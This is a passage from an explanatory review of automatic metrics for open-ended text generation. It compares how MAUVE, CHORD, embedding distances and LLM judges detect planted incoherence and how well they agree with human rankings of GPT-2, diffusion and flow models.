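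The comparison between encoders mixes several differences, since Qwen3.5-27B has more than 30 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large and was the only one given a prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied how they extracted the vectors from each model, while keeping the kernel distance. The next table covers all 40 combinations of damage type and strength. "Reversed" means that the metric reacted reliably more to paraphrase than to damage, which never happened with Qwen3.5-27B.

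| Vector | Qwen3.5-27B: detected | GPT-2 Large: detected | GPT-2 Large: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, coherence prompt | 38 | 8 | 19 |
| Last token, generic prompt | 30 | 8 | 19 |
| Last token, no prompt | 29 | 8 | 17 |
| Average of all tokens | 26 | 24 | 0 |

Even without a prompt, Qwen's last token detected 29 of the 40 combinations and GPT-2's only 8, so most of the gap comes from the model. The coherence prompt adds a useful number of detections, but only if the model can follow it. Size alone isn't enough, since with the prompt GPT-2 XL detected 2 of the 40 and the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B detected 20.

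Averaging GPT-2's token vectors looks like the easiest fix for anyone who wants to keep the model, since it tripled the number of detections and removed every reversal. This result is consistent with the suspected stray signal near the end of the edited texts. However, the experiment used kernel distance, so it doesn't show how well averaging would work with MAUVE's clusters.

### Embedding models and LLM judges

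GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA are old encoders, so Liu and colleagues also tried three embedding models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-Embedding, E5-Mistral and GTE-Qwen2. All three detected broken transitions and topic drift, but none detected reversed causes, and they detected contradictions only with some instructions. Instructing the models to represent the passage's logical coherence didn't consistently help them detect the last two errors.

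The embedding models may have failed on reversed causes because of their size, since CHORD's own 9-billion-parameter version also failed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that specialized embedding models are worse than prompted hidden states from models of the same size.

LLM judges did better. The researchers had Qwen3.5-27B rate each passage for coherence, once on a plain scale from 0 to 10 and once with G-Eval, a method that follows a written rubric and averages the possible ratings by their probabilities. Both judges detected all nine kinds of damage:

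| Edit | Plain judge | G-Eval | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Reversed cause | 9.5 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| Contradiction | 16.2 | 9.9 | 84.3 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that CHORD's responses are much larger than the judges'. This could help when a researcher has only a few texts, but the judges' scores hardly changed for the paraphrases, which is just as desirable. The judges also rate each passage, so a researcher can find the faulty ones. CHORD compares whole collections, so unlike these judges it can in principle also penalize repetition across texts. These results give little reason to prefer CHORD to a judge that uses the same model for detecting incoherence alone.

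### Incoherence or changed content

Liu and colleagues designed CHORD to detect incoherence and then tested it with planted errors that make text incoherent. They acknowledge this and describe the test as a diagnosis of one ability, not a full measure of quality. The other metrics' failure still matters because people use them to evaluate text containing such errors. But another metric could have done best on a test built around grammar or dull plots.

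A paraphrase is also an imperfect control for a contradiction, because it keeps the content that a contradiction changes. In one of the paper's examples, "the worst kind of media free-for-all" becomes "the most respectful kind of media coverage". A metric's score could change because of the new claim, without the metric detecting that the claim conflicts with the rest of the passage. A stricter control would change a claim consistently throughout the passage, so that the content changed but the passage still made sense.

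The same objection applies to some of the other examples. One broken transition adds "but the moon is made of green cheese" to a sentence about a suicide. A metric could detect this error from the change of topic alone, and MiniLM, a general sentence encoder, did detect broken transitions even though it completely missed reordered sentences. The paper's example of a reversed cause changes "You may opt out at any time" to "You may opt in at any time", which reverses a permission and contains no cause.

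The evidence that CHORD responds to the order of ideas is stronger. Reordering sentences keeps every word and claim, so changed content can't explain a response of 358, against 6.0 for paraphrases. The answers Qwen would have written to the prompt also give some support. "Incoherent" was a more frequent answer for damaged texts than for paraphrases, although many answers expressed no clear judgement.

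CHORD is unlikely to have been detecting only the style of Qwen-written text, although its encoder and the model that edited the passages both belong to the Qwen family. When Liu and colleagues repeated the edits with a Mistral model, CHORD detected 11 of the 12 combinations of model-written damage type and strength, compared with 10 with the Qwen edits.

In the main tests, every passage in the damaged collection had an error, whereas a real system may make one only occasionally. Liu and colleagues tested a lower rate in a separate safety experiment by replacing some of 1,000 harmless chatbot answers with harmful ones. CHORD detected the change once 5% of the answers were harmful. With a prompt about harm, its score changed more at high rates, but the coherence prompt also detected the change at 5%. CHORD's vectors therefore capture more than coherence, and a high score on real text doesn't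 by itself identify the fault. Planted errors in human passages also don't show how well a metric ranks real systems, so the next section compares CHORD and the other metrics with human judgements.

### Do MAUVE's clusters encode coherence?

Pimentel and colleagues based their view that MAUVE's clusters are sensitive to coherence mainly on the test in which they swapped the first halves of texts. An advantage of this design is that the collection as a whole kept the same sentences and only their combinations changed. But each new text joined two unrelated documents, so a change of subject could explain the result as well as a loss of logic.

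Tests with planted errors support the narrower explanation. With GPT-2's vectors, MAUVE detected sentences from unrelated documents, but it didn't distinguish contradictions, reversed causes or reordered sentences from harmless paraphrases. He et al. had also found that swapping sentences within a paragraph didn't reliably lower the score. Both failures involve errors that leave the subject of the text largely unchanged.

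The contents of MAUVE's clusters support the same conclusion. Pillutla and colleagues examined 21 clusters of news articles with at least 20 texts each, and seven contained articles from only one or two websites. One cluster held only Australian newspapers and another only investment sites, although MAUVE had no information about the articles' sources. Such clusters can reveal that a text changes subject or source halfway through, but two articles on the same subject could easily share a cluster even if one of them contradicts itself.

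The insensitivity to missing articles that Pimentel and colleagues found also depends on the encoder. MAUVE with ELECTRA uses the same clustering method but penalizes missing articles heavily. Liu and colleagues detected contradictions with Qwen's vectors even when they used MAUVE's clusters to compare them.

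## Agreement with human rankings of open-ended text

Planted errors show which faults a metric can detect, but researchers mostly use metrics to choose between real systems. To test a metric for this use, they rank several systems based on people's comparisons of their texts, then check how closely the metric's ranking matches.

### The 2021 MAUVE study

Much of the evidence for MAUVE comes from a study of this kind in the 2021 paper. Pillutla and colleagues compared nine sources of text: human writers and the four sizes of GPT-2, each with ancestral and nucleus sampling. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read the opening of a web page and two continuations from different sources. They used a five-point scale to judge which was more interesting, which made more sense and which seemed more human.

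Nine sources form 36 pairs. The researchers collected 90 ratings for each pair, or 3,240 in all, from 214 workers, and paid 40 cents per rating. They limited the texts to 256 tokens, about 190 words, because people find longer machine texts hard to evaluate.

They turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source *i* a strength *w*ᵢ such that

P(raters prefer *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)))

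Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 0.2 gives 55%. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric's ranking of the eight GPT-2 systems and the human rankings. The Zipf coefficient measures how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones.

| Metric | Human-like | Makes sense | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.952 | 0.857 | 0.810 |
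| Zipf coefficient | 0.833 | 0.690 | 0.524 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.810 | 0.738 | 0.643 |
| Distinct four-token sequences | 0.738 | 0.595 | 0.524 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.595 | 0.524 | 0.405 |
| Share of texts that end in repetition | −0.167 | −0.071 | −0.143 |

MAUVE had the highest correlation on all three questions. The repetition measure was useless here, probably because none of the eight systems used greedy decoding and few of their texts ended in a loop.

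### How much eight systems can show

For eight systems without ties, Spearman's coefficient reduces to

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 84

where *d* is the difference between a system's place in the human ranking and its place in the metric's ranking. Swapping two neighbours adds 2 to the sum and lowers the coefficient by 0.024. MAUVE's 0.952 therefore means that its ranking differs from the human one by two swaps of neighbours. A metric that put one system three places too high and kept the rest in order would get 0.857, MAUVE's figure for making sense.

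The coefficient is also very uncertain because it is based on only eight systems. If these were a random sample of possible systems, a standard approximation would put the 95% confidence interval for 0.952 at roughly 0.75 to 0.99. That range includes the results for generative perplexity and the Zipf coefficient, so the study is only weak evidence that MAUVE is better than either.

The human ranking is uncertain too. With nucleus sampling, the published strengths are −15.9 for GPT-2 Small, −3.4 for Medium, 12.6 for Large and 15.7 for XL. With ancestral sampling, XL has 9.0. These figures appear to be strengths multiplied by 100, because an actual gap of 31.6 between XL and Small would mean that raters almost never preferred Small. If so, raters would choose XL over Small about 58% of the time, and nucleus over ancestral sampling for XL about 52% of the time.

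With 90 ratings per pair, the standard error of the difference between two strengths is about 10 on this scale. The gap between XL and Small is reliable. But XL with either sampling method and Large with nucleus sampling are within 7 points of one another, so a repeat of the study could easily rank them differently.

### Scoring the texts that raters read

The 2021 correlations compare human ratings of short texts with MAUVE scores for much longer ones. The raters saw at most 256 tokens, while MAUVE used texts of up to 1,024. Liu and colleagues therefore recovered the texts from the published ratings and scored those instead. The new calculation also differs in other ways:

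| | 2021 scores | 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Texts per system | 5,000 | 578 to 606 |
| Clusters in MAUVE | 500 | about 50 to 60 |
| Human collection | Continuations of the same prompts | Other web pages |

The human rankings come from the same 3,240 ratings. The next table gives the new Spearman correlations. For generative perplexity and unigram entropy, a score closer to the human value counts as better.

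| Metric | Human-like | Makes sense | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE, GPT-2 | −0.21 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| MAUVE, ELECTRA | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Fréchet distance, BERT | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Kernel distance, MiniLM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CHORD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Unigram entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

With its default encoder, MAUVE's correlation with human judgments of human-likeness fell from 0.952 to −0.21. Its Kendall correlation was 0.00, meaning that it ordered 14 of the 28 pairs of systems as people did, as many as expected by chance. The negative value therefore doesn't mean that MAUVE reversed the human ranking.

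Every other metric in the table did reasonably well on these texts, so the texts were not the problem. Liu and colleagues note that MAUVE's scores for the eight systems were close together, which they link to its sensitivity to length. The smaller sample may also have contributed, because it is well below the few thousand texts that MAUVE's documentation recommends.

ELECTRA's better result may come from the encoder, from the way the token vectors are combined, or from both. The GPT-2 version uses the vector of each text's last token, whereas the ELECTRA version averages the vectors of all the tokens. Averaging GPT-2's vectors also helped considerably in the tests with planted errors. Scoring these eight systems with averaged GPT-2 vectors and MAUVE's clusters would help separate the two effects, but nobody has done this yet.

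CHORD, the metric that prompts a language model to consider coherence, did best on two of the three questions. Its correlation of 0.98 means that its ranking differs from the human one by a single swap of neighbouring systems, while the Fréchet distance's 0.95 means two swaps. Eight systems are too few to show that this difference is real. Rewording CHORD's prompt in three ways left its correlations unchanged. On the question of how interesting the text was, the kernel distance with MiniLM, a far smaller encoder, did slightly better than CHORD.

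The 2021 result still holds for long texts and large samples, but the rescoring shows that it doesn't carry over to a few hundred short texts per system. Many researchers have no more than that.

### How text length changes the ranking

Liu and colleagues also tested length directly, on texts that models wrote without a prompt. They used two sizes of GPT-2, two diffusion models (SEDD and MDLM), and two flow models (LangFlow and ELF-L), which gradually transform random noise into text. They cut each text after the last complete sentence within a length limit, then computed MAUVE with GPT-2's vectors on ten sets of 500 texts. The table gives the average score, with the rank in brackets.

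| Limit in tokens | Human | MDLM | SEDD | ELF-L | LangFlow | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.95 (1) | 0.92 (2) | 0.91 (3) | 0.80 (4) | 0.75 (5) | 0.74 (6) | 0.70 (7) |
| 256 | 0.94 (1) | 0.91 (2) | 0.89 (3) | 0.79 (4) | 0.72 (5) | 0.70 (6) | 0.67 (7) |
| 384 | 0.94 (1) | 0.90 (2) | 0.88 (3) | 0.73 (4) | 0.66 (5) | 0.62 (6) | 0.58 (7) |
| 512 | 0.95 (1) | 0.88 (3) | 0.89 (2) | 0.06 (7) | 0.65 (6) | 0.84 (4) | 0.83 (5) |
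| 1,024 | 0.95 (1) | 0.85 (3) | 0.89 (2) | 0.03 (7) | 0.63 (6) | 0.81 (4) | 0.78 (5) |

When texts were cut at 512 tokens instead of 384, ELF-L's score dropped from 0.73 to 0.06 while GPT-2 Large's rose from 0.58 to 0.83. This may be because GPT-2's last-token vector mostly reflects the end of a text, so moving the cut changes which passage the metric measures. That is more plausible than the last hundred words or so making ELF-L's texts nearly worthless and GPT-2 Large's much better.

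The row for 1,024 tokens needs particular care because the metric compares texts of different lengths at that limit. ELF-L's texts are about 930 tokens long, and the others' are about 490.

In this test, GPT-2's MAUVE score first fell and then jumped as its texts got longer, whereas the 2021 test found a steady fall. The 2021 test used continuations of web pages and larger samples. CHORD's scores also changed with length, as did how it ranked the diffusion and flow models against each other. At every length, however, it placed human text closest to the reference collection, then GPT-2, then the diffusion and flow models.

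### Diffusion models that MAUVE ranks above GPT-2

To find out which grouping readers would support, the researchers had two annotators compare ten pairs of machine and human texts for each of the six models. Each text was 120 to 190 tokens long. The annotators didn't know which text was human, and chose the better and more coherent one or declared a tie.

The table combines their choices with three automatic scores for texts of up to 512 tokens. CHORD is a distance, so lower is better. The LLM judge is Qwen3.5-27B, using the plain 0-to-10 scale from the tests with planted errors.

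| Source | MAUVE | CHORD | LLM judge | Human text preferred | Model text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 0.17 | 3.96 | – | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 19.84 | 2.02 | 45% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 28.37 | 1.67 | 50% | 35% |
| ELF-L | 0.09 | 51.19 | 1.08 | 80% | 20% |
| SEDD | 0.89 | 57.05 | 0.85 | 80% | 15% |
| MDLM | 0.87 | 57.97 | 0.83 | 100% | 0% |
| LangFlow | 0.65 | 52.58 | 0.52 | 95% | 0% |

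MAUVE ranked SEDD and MDLM above both GPT-2 models, but annotators chose the human text over MDLM's every time. One of SEDD's texts includes the sentence "She's popular and she's popular." One of LangFlow's texts repeats "Arsenal", "REUTERS" and fragments of picture captions. Cutting the texts to the length the annotators read increases the disagreement, because at 128 and 256 tokens MAUVE ranked all four diffusion and flow models above GPT-2.

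The annotators never compared GPT-2 with a diffusion model directly, so the human ranking of the two groups is indirect, though still fairly secure. Human text led GPT-2's by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −20 to 47.5) and the diffusion and flow models' by 80 points (63.7 to 93.8). The annotators agreed on 49 of the 60 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

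Ten pairs per model are too few to rank the individual models with confidence. The two GPT-2 models are also larger than most of the others, so the gap may partly reflect size. But ELF-L is nearly twice the size of GPT-2 Medium and lost to human text far more often.

A smaller test on continuations gave another odd ranking. GPT-2 Medium at a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, got a MAUVE score of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for human continuations and 0.80 for the same model with nucleus sampling. Nobody rated the texts in this test. It also had only 80 texts per side, and therefore about eight clusters, so the scores are very coarse.

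### Contrastive search and contrastive decoding

A similar conflict appeared earlier with two decoding methods for the same model. Contrastive search, described in the section on scoring without human text, penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones. Contrastive decoding picks the token with the highest ratio of a large model's probability to a small model's. Suppose the large model gives "door" a probability of 0.5 and "hatch" 0.2, while the small model gives them 0.5 and 0.05. The ratios are 1 and 4, so the method picks "hatch". To avoid absurd choices, it considers only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's.

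Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, applied both methods to GPT-2 XL. Four native speakers judged which of the two methods' texts a human was more likely to have written, considering coherence, fluency and content, for 150 prompts from three collections.

| Texts | MAUVE: search | MAUVE: decoding | Raters chose search | Raters chose decoding |
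|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.841 | 0.922 | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| Wikipedia | 0.780 | 0.915 | 65% | 33% |
| Stories | 0.847 | 0.932 | 67% | 32% |

Contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE in all three collections, but the raters preferred contrastive search by about two to one. The raters were judging human-likeness, which MAUVE is meant to measure, so a difference in criteria alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

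MAUVE did agree with human raters in some comparisons of these systems. In the original evaluation of contrastive decoding, raters preferred it to nucleus sampling and typical sampling in all six comparisons, and MAUVE also scored it higher in each one.

The conflict is also harder to interpret because Su and Xu, following earlier work, computed MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of texts that ran to 256. In one of their examples, the text from contrastive decoding starts repeating "company" and "platoon" after about 90 words and continues to the end, so most of the repetition falls outside the part that MAUVE scored.

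The raters also saw one pair of texts at a time, so they couldn't notice whether a method's texts resembled one another. MAUVE would penalise such resemblance. Contrastive search may produce better individual texts and still cover less of what people write. Su also helped develop contrastive search, so a replication by another group is desirable.

Su and Xu suggest judging systems by the balance between coherence and diversity, the measure of repetition used earlier. Coherence is the average log-probability that OPT, a separate language model, gives the continuation after reading the prompt. On news, contrastive search scored better on both measures (94% diversity and −1.39 coherence) than contrastive decoding (92% and −2.16). But greedy decoding had the best coherence of all (−0.47) and a diversity of only 4%, so a researcher needs a rule for weighing the two scores.

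### When the metrics contradict one another

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, examined how often such trade-offs arise. They scored more than 1.8 million continuations for coherence, diversity and generative perplexity. The continuations came from six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with 59 decoding settings per model. They left out MAUVE because it does not score individual texts.

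One system beat another on a prompt only if at least one metric rated it better and none rated it worse. The 354 systems form 62,481 pairs. One system beat the other on at least 90% of the prompts in only 75 pairs for Wikipedia, 546 for stories and 878 for news. For nearly every pair, then, the three metrics often contradicted one another or showed no difference.

A single ranking can hide cases where no system is clearly better than another. The researchers ranked the systems with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, using comparisons based on the metrics instead of human choices. But when they compared the top four systems on Wikipedia prompts with a method that allows systems to be incomparable, the best-supported conclusion was that none of the four was better than any other.

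They also combined the three metrics into one score, Q\*Text:

Q\*Text = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *M*ᵢ exp(−*α*ᵢ(*M*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)²) / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

*M*ᵢ is a metric rescaled from 0 to 1, *w*ᵢ is its weight, *μ*ᵢ is its ideal value, and *α*ᵢ sets how quickly the score falls as the metric moves away from that ideal. Extremely predictable or extremely varied text therefore loses points, as most readers would want.

Bradley–Terry ranking and Q\*Text can produce opposite results from the same three metrics. On Wikipedia prompts, the Bradley–Terry ranking placed Qwen 2 with a very wide beam search eighth out of 354, whereas Q\*Text generally gave beam search low scores because its output was repetitive. Human raters in earlier work by the same group also rated moderate beam widths poorly. But the researchers chose Q\*Text's nine parameters to maximise its correlation with those ratings, so its agreement with them is not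 an independent test.

None of the three components checks facts, either. In one example, the prompt describes an officer's career up to 1950. The human continuation scored 87.33, and GPT-2 XL's scored 86.69 even though it placed the officer in the United States Army Air Forces, which no longer existed by then. Gibberish scored 0.02 on the same scale.

### How reliable are the raters?

All these comparisons treat human choices as the standard. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested that assumption by asking 780 Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 XL and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. On stories, accuracy fell from 62% with GPT-2 XL to 48% with GPT-3.

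The workers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.10 for GPT-2 and 0.05 for GPT-3. Yet the workers called about half of their answers definite for each model.

In a sample of 150 explanations, workers commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content. They also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with some treating spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine. Short training with instructions or examples raised their accuracy at telling GPT-3 text from human text to 55% at best.

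Other work supports this. *COMPASS* (2022), a paper on a tool for novelists, reports that Ippolito and colleagues hid a check question among story evaluations and that workers did little better than chance on it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a study by Karpinska and colleagues as evidence that distinguishing machine text from human text now requires experts such as English teachers.

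These findings are less damaging to the MAUVE study than they look. The study used GPT-2, whose text workers could still distinguish from human writing slightly better than chance, and its 90 ratings per pair average out much of the individual noise. Several very different metrics also correlate highly with the same human ranking, which suggests that the ranking contains real information. But averaging can't remove a bias that most workers share. If they looked mainly at spelling and style, the ranking for "makes sense" may partly reflect surface fluency.

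Su and Xu used four graders, and Liu and colleagues used two annotators. These small panels may have read more closely, but their results depend heavily on a few people's tastes.

### Human-likeness as a goal for stronger models

The human rankings that support or contradict MAUVE are of text generated by GPT-2 and small diffusion models. These models' faults include repetitive loops and nonsense, so text closer to human writing is nearly always better. Current models write far better, so the text closest to human writing may not be the best.

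The GPT-3 result shows part of the problem. If readers can't tell a model's text from a human's, asking them which text is more human-like mostly produces noise. A metric may still detect a difference between the two collections, but its score doesn't show whether readers would consider the difference a fault. A model's text can differ from the human collection because it avoids clumsy sentences or because it fills every story with the same stock phrases.

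Readers sometimes prefer machine-generated text, as experts did with GPT-3's long answers in a study by Xu and colleagues. Clark and colleagues recommend judging a text by how useful it is for its purpose instead of how human it seems. The nearest equivalent for a corpus metric is to choose the human collection more selectively, for example by using published stories instead of unfiltered posts, so that the metric still rewards resemblance to human text but the text is better written.

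### LLM judges on the same texts

A researcher can ask an LLM judge about quality directly instead of using resemblance as a substitute. In the comparison of GPT-2 with diffusion and flow models, the judge's ratings matched the annotators' choices well. If the six models are ranked by how far human text led them, the published figures give a Spearman correlation of 0.93 for the judge, 0.93 for CHORD and −0.23 for MAUVE. Six models with ten pairs each are too few to show that the judge and CHORD are equally good, but MAUVE's failure is clear.

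The judge rated human text only 3.96 out of 10, although it was told to ignore a cut-off ending. This is probably because the researchers joined documents and cut them into blocks of exactly 512 tokens, so many blocks change subject partway through. ELF-L's texts were long enough not to need joining, which may have helped its rating. The machine texts averaged between 0.5 and 2, so the test is also weak evidence of how the judge would rank good writing.

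Known biases of LLM judges had little chance to affect this test. Oliva and colleagues review research finding that judges can favour longer answers, polished answers with factual errors, and text that is familiar to the judging model. The texts in this test were all about the same length, and none came from a model related to Qwen. When current chatbots are compared, their answers usually differ in length, and one of the chatbots may come from the same family as the judge.

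Familiarity bias, a judge model's preference for text to which it assigns high probability, is a particular problem for open-ended writing because the judge will tend to favor conventional stories over surprising ones. Generative perplexity has a similar weakness. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the bias toward models from the judge's own family, but two models trained on similar text may both favor conventional writing.

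Oliva and colleagues also report that an LLM judge's scores can change with the wording of the prompt, even when the quality of the text stays the same, and that judges have been inconsistent with expert evaluators. In one study, asking a judge to explain its ratings brought them closer to people's ratings. AlpacaEval LC, which uses GPT-4 to compare models, corrects for response length. In a broader comparison cited by Oliva and colleagues, judges agreed with people better than older metrics did, but the correlations were still low to moderate and varied greatly between methods.
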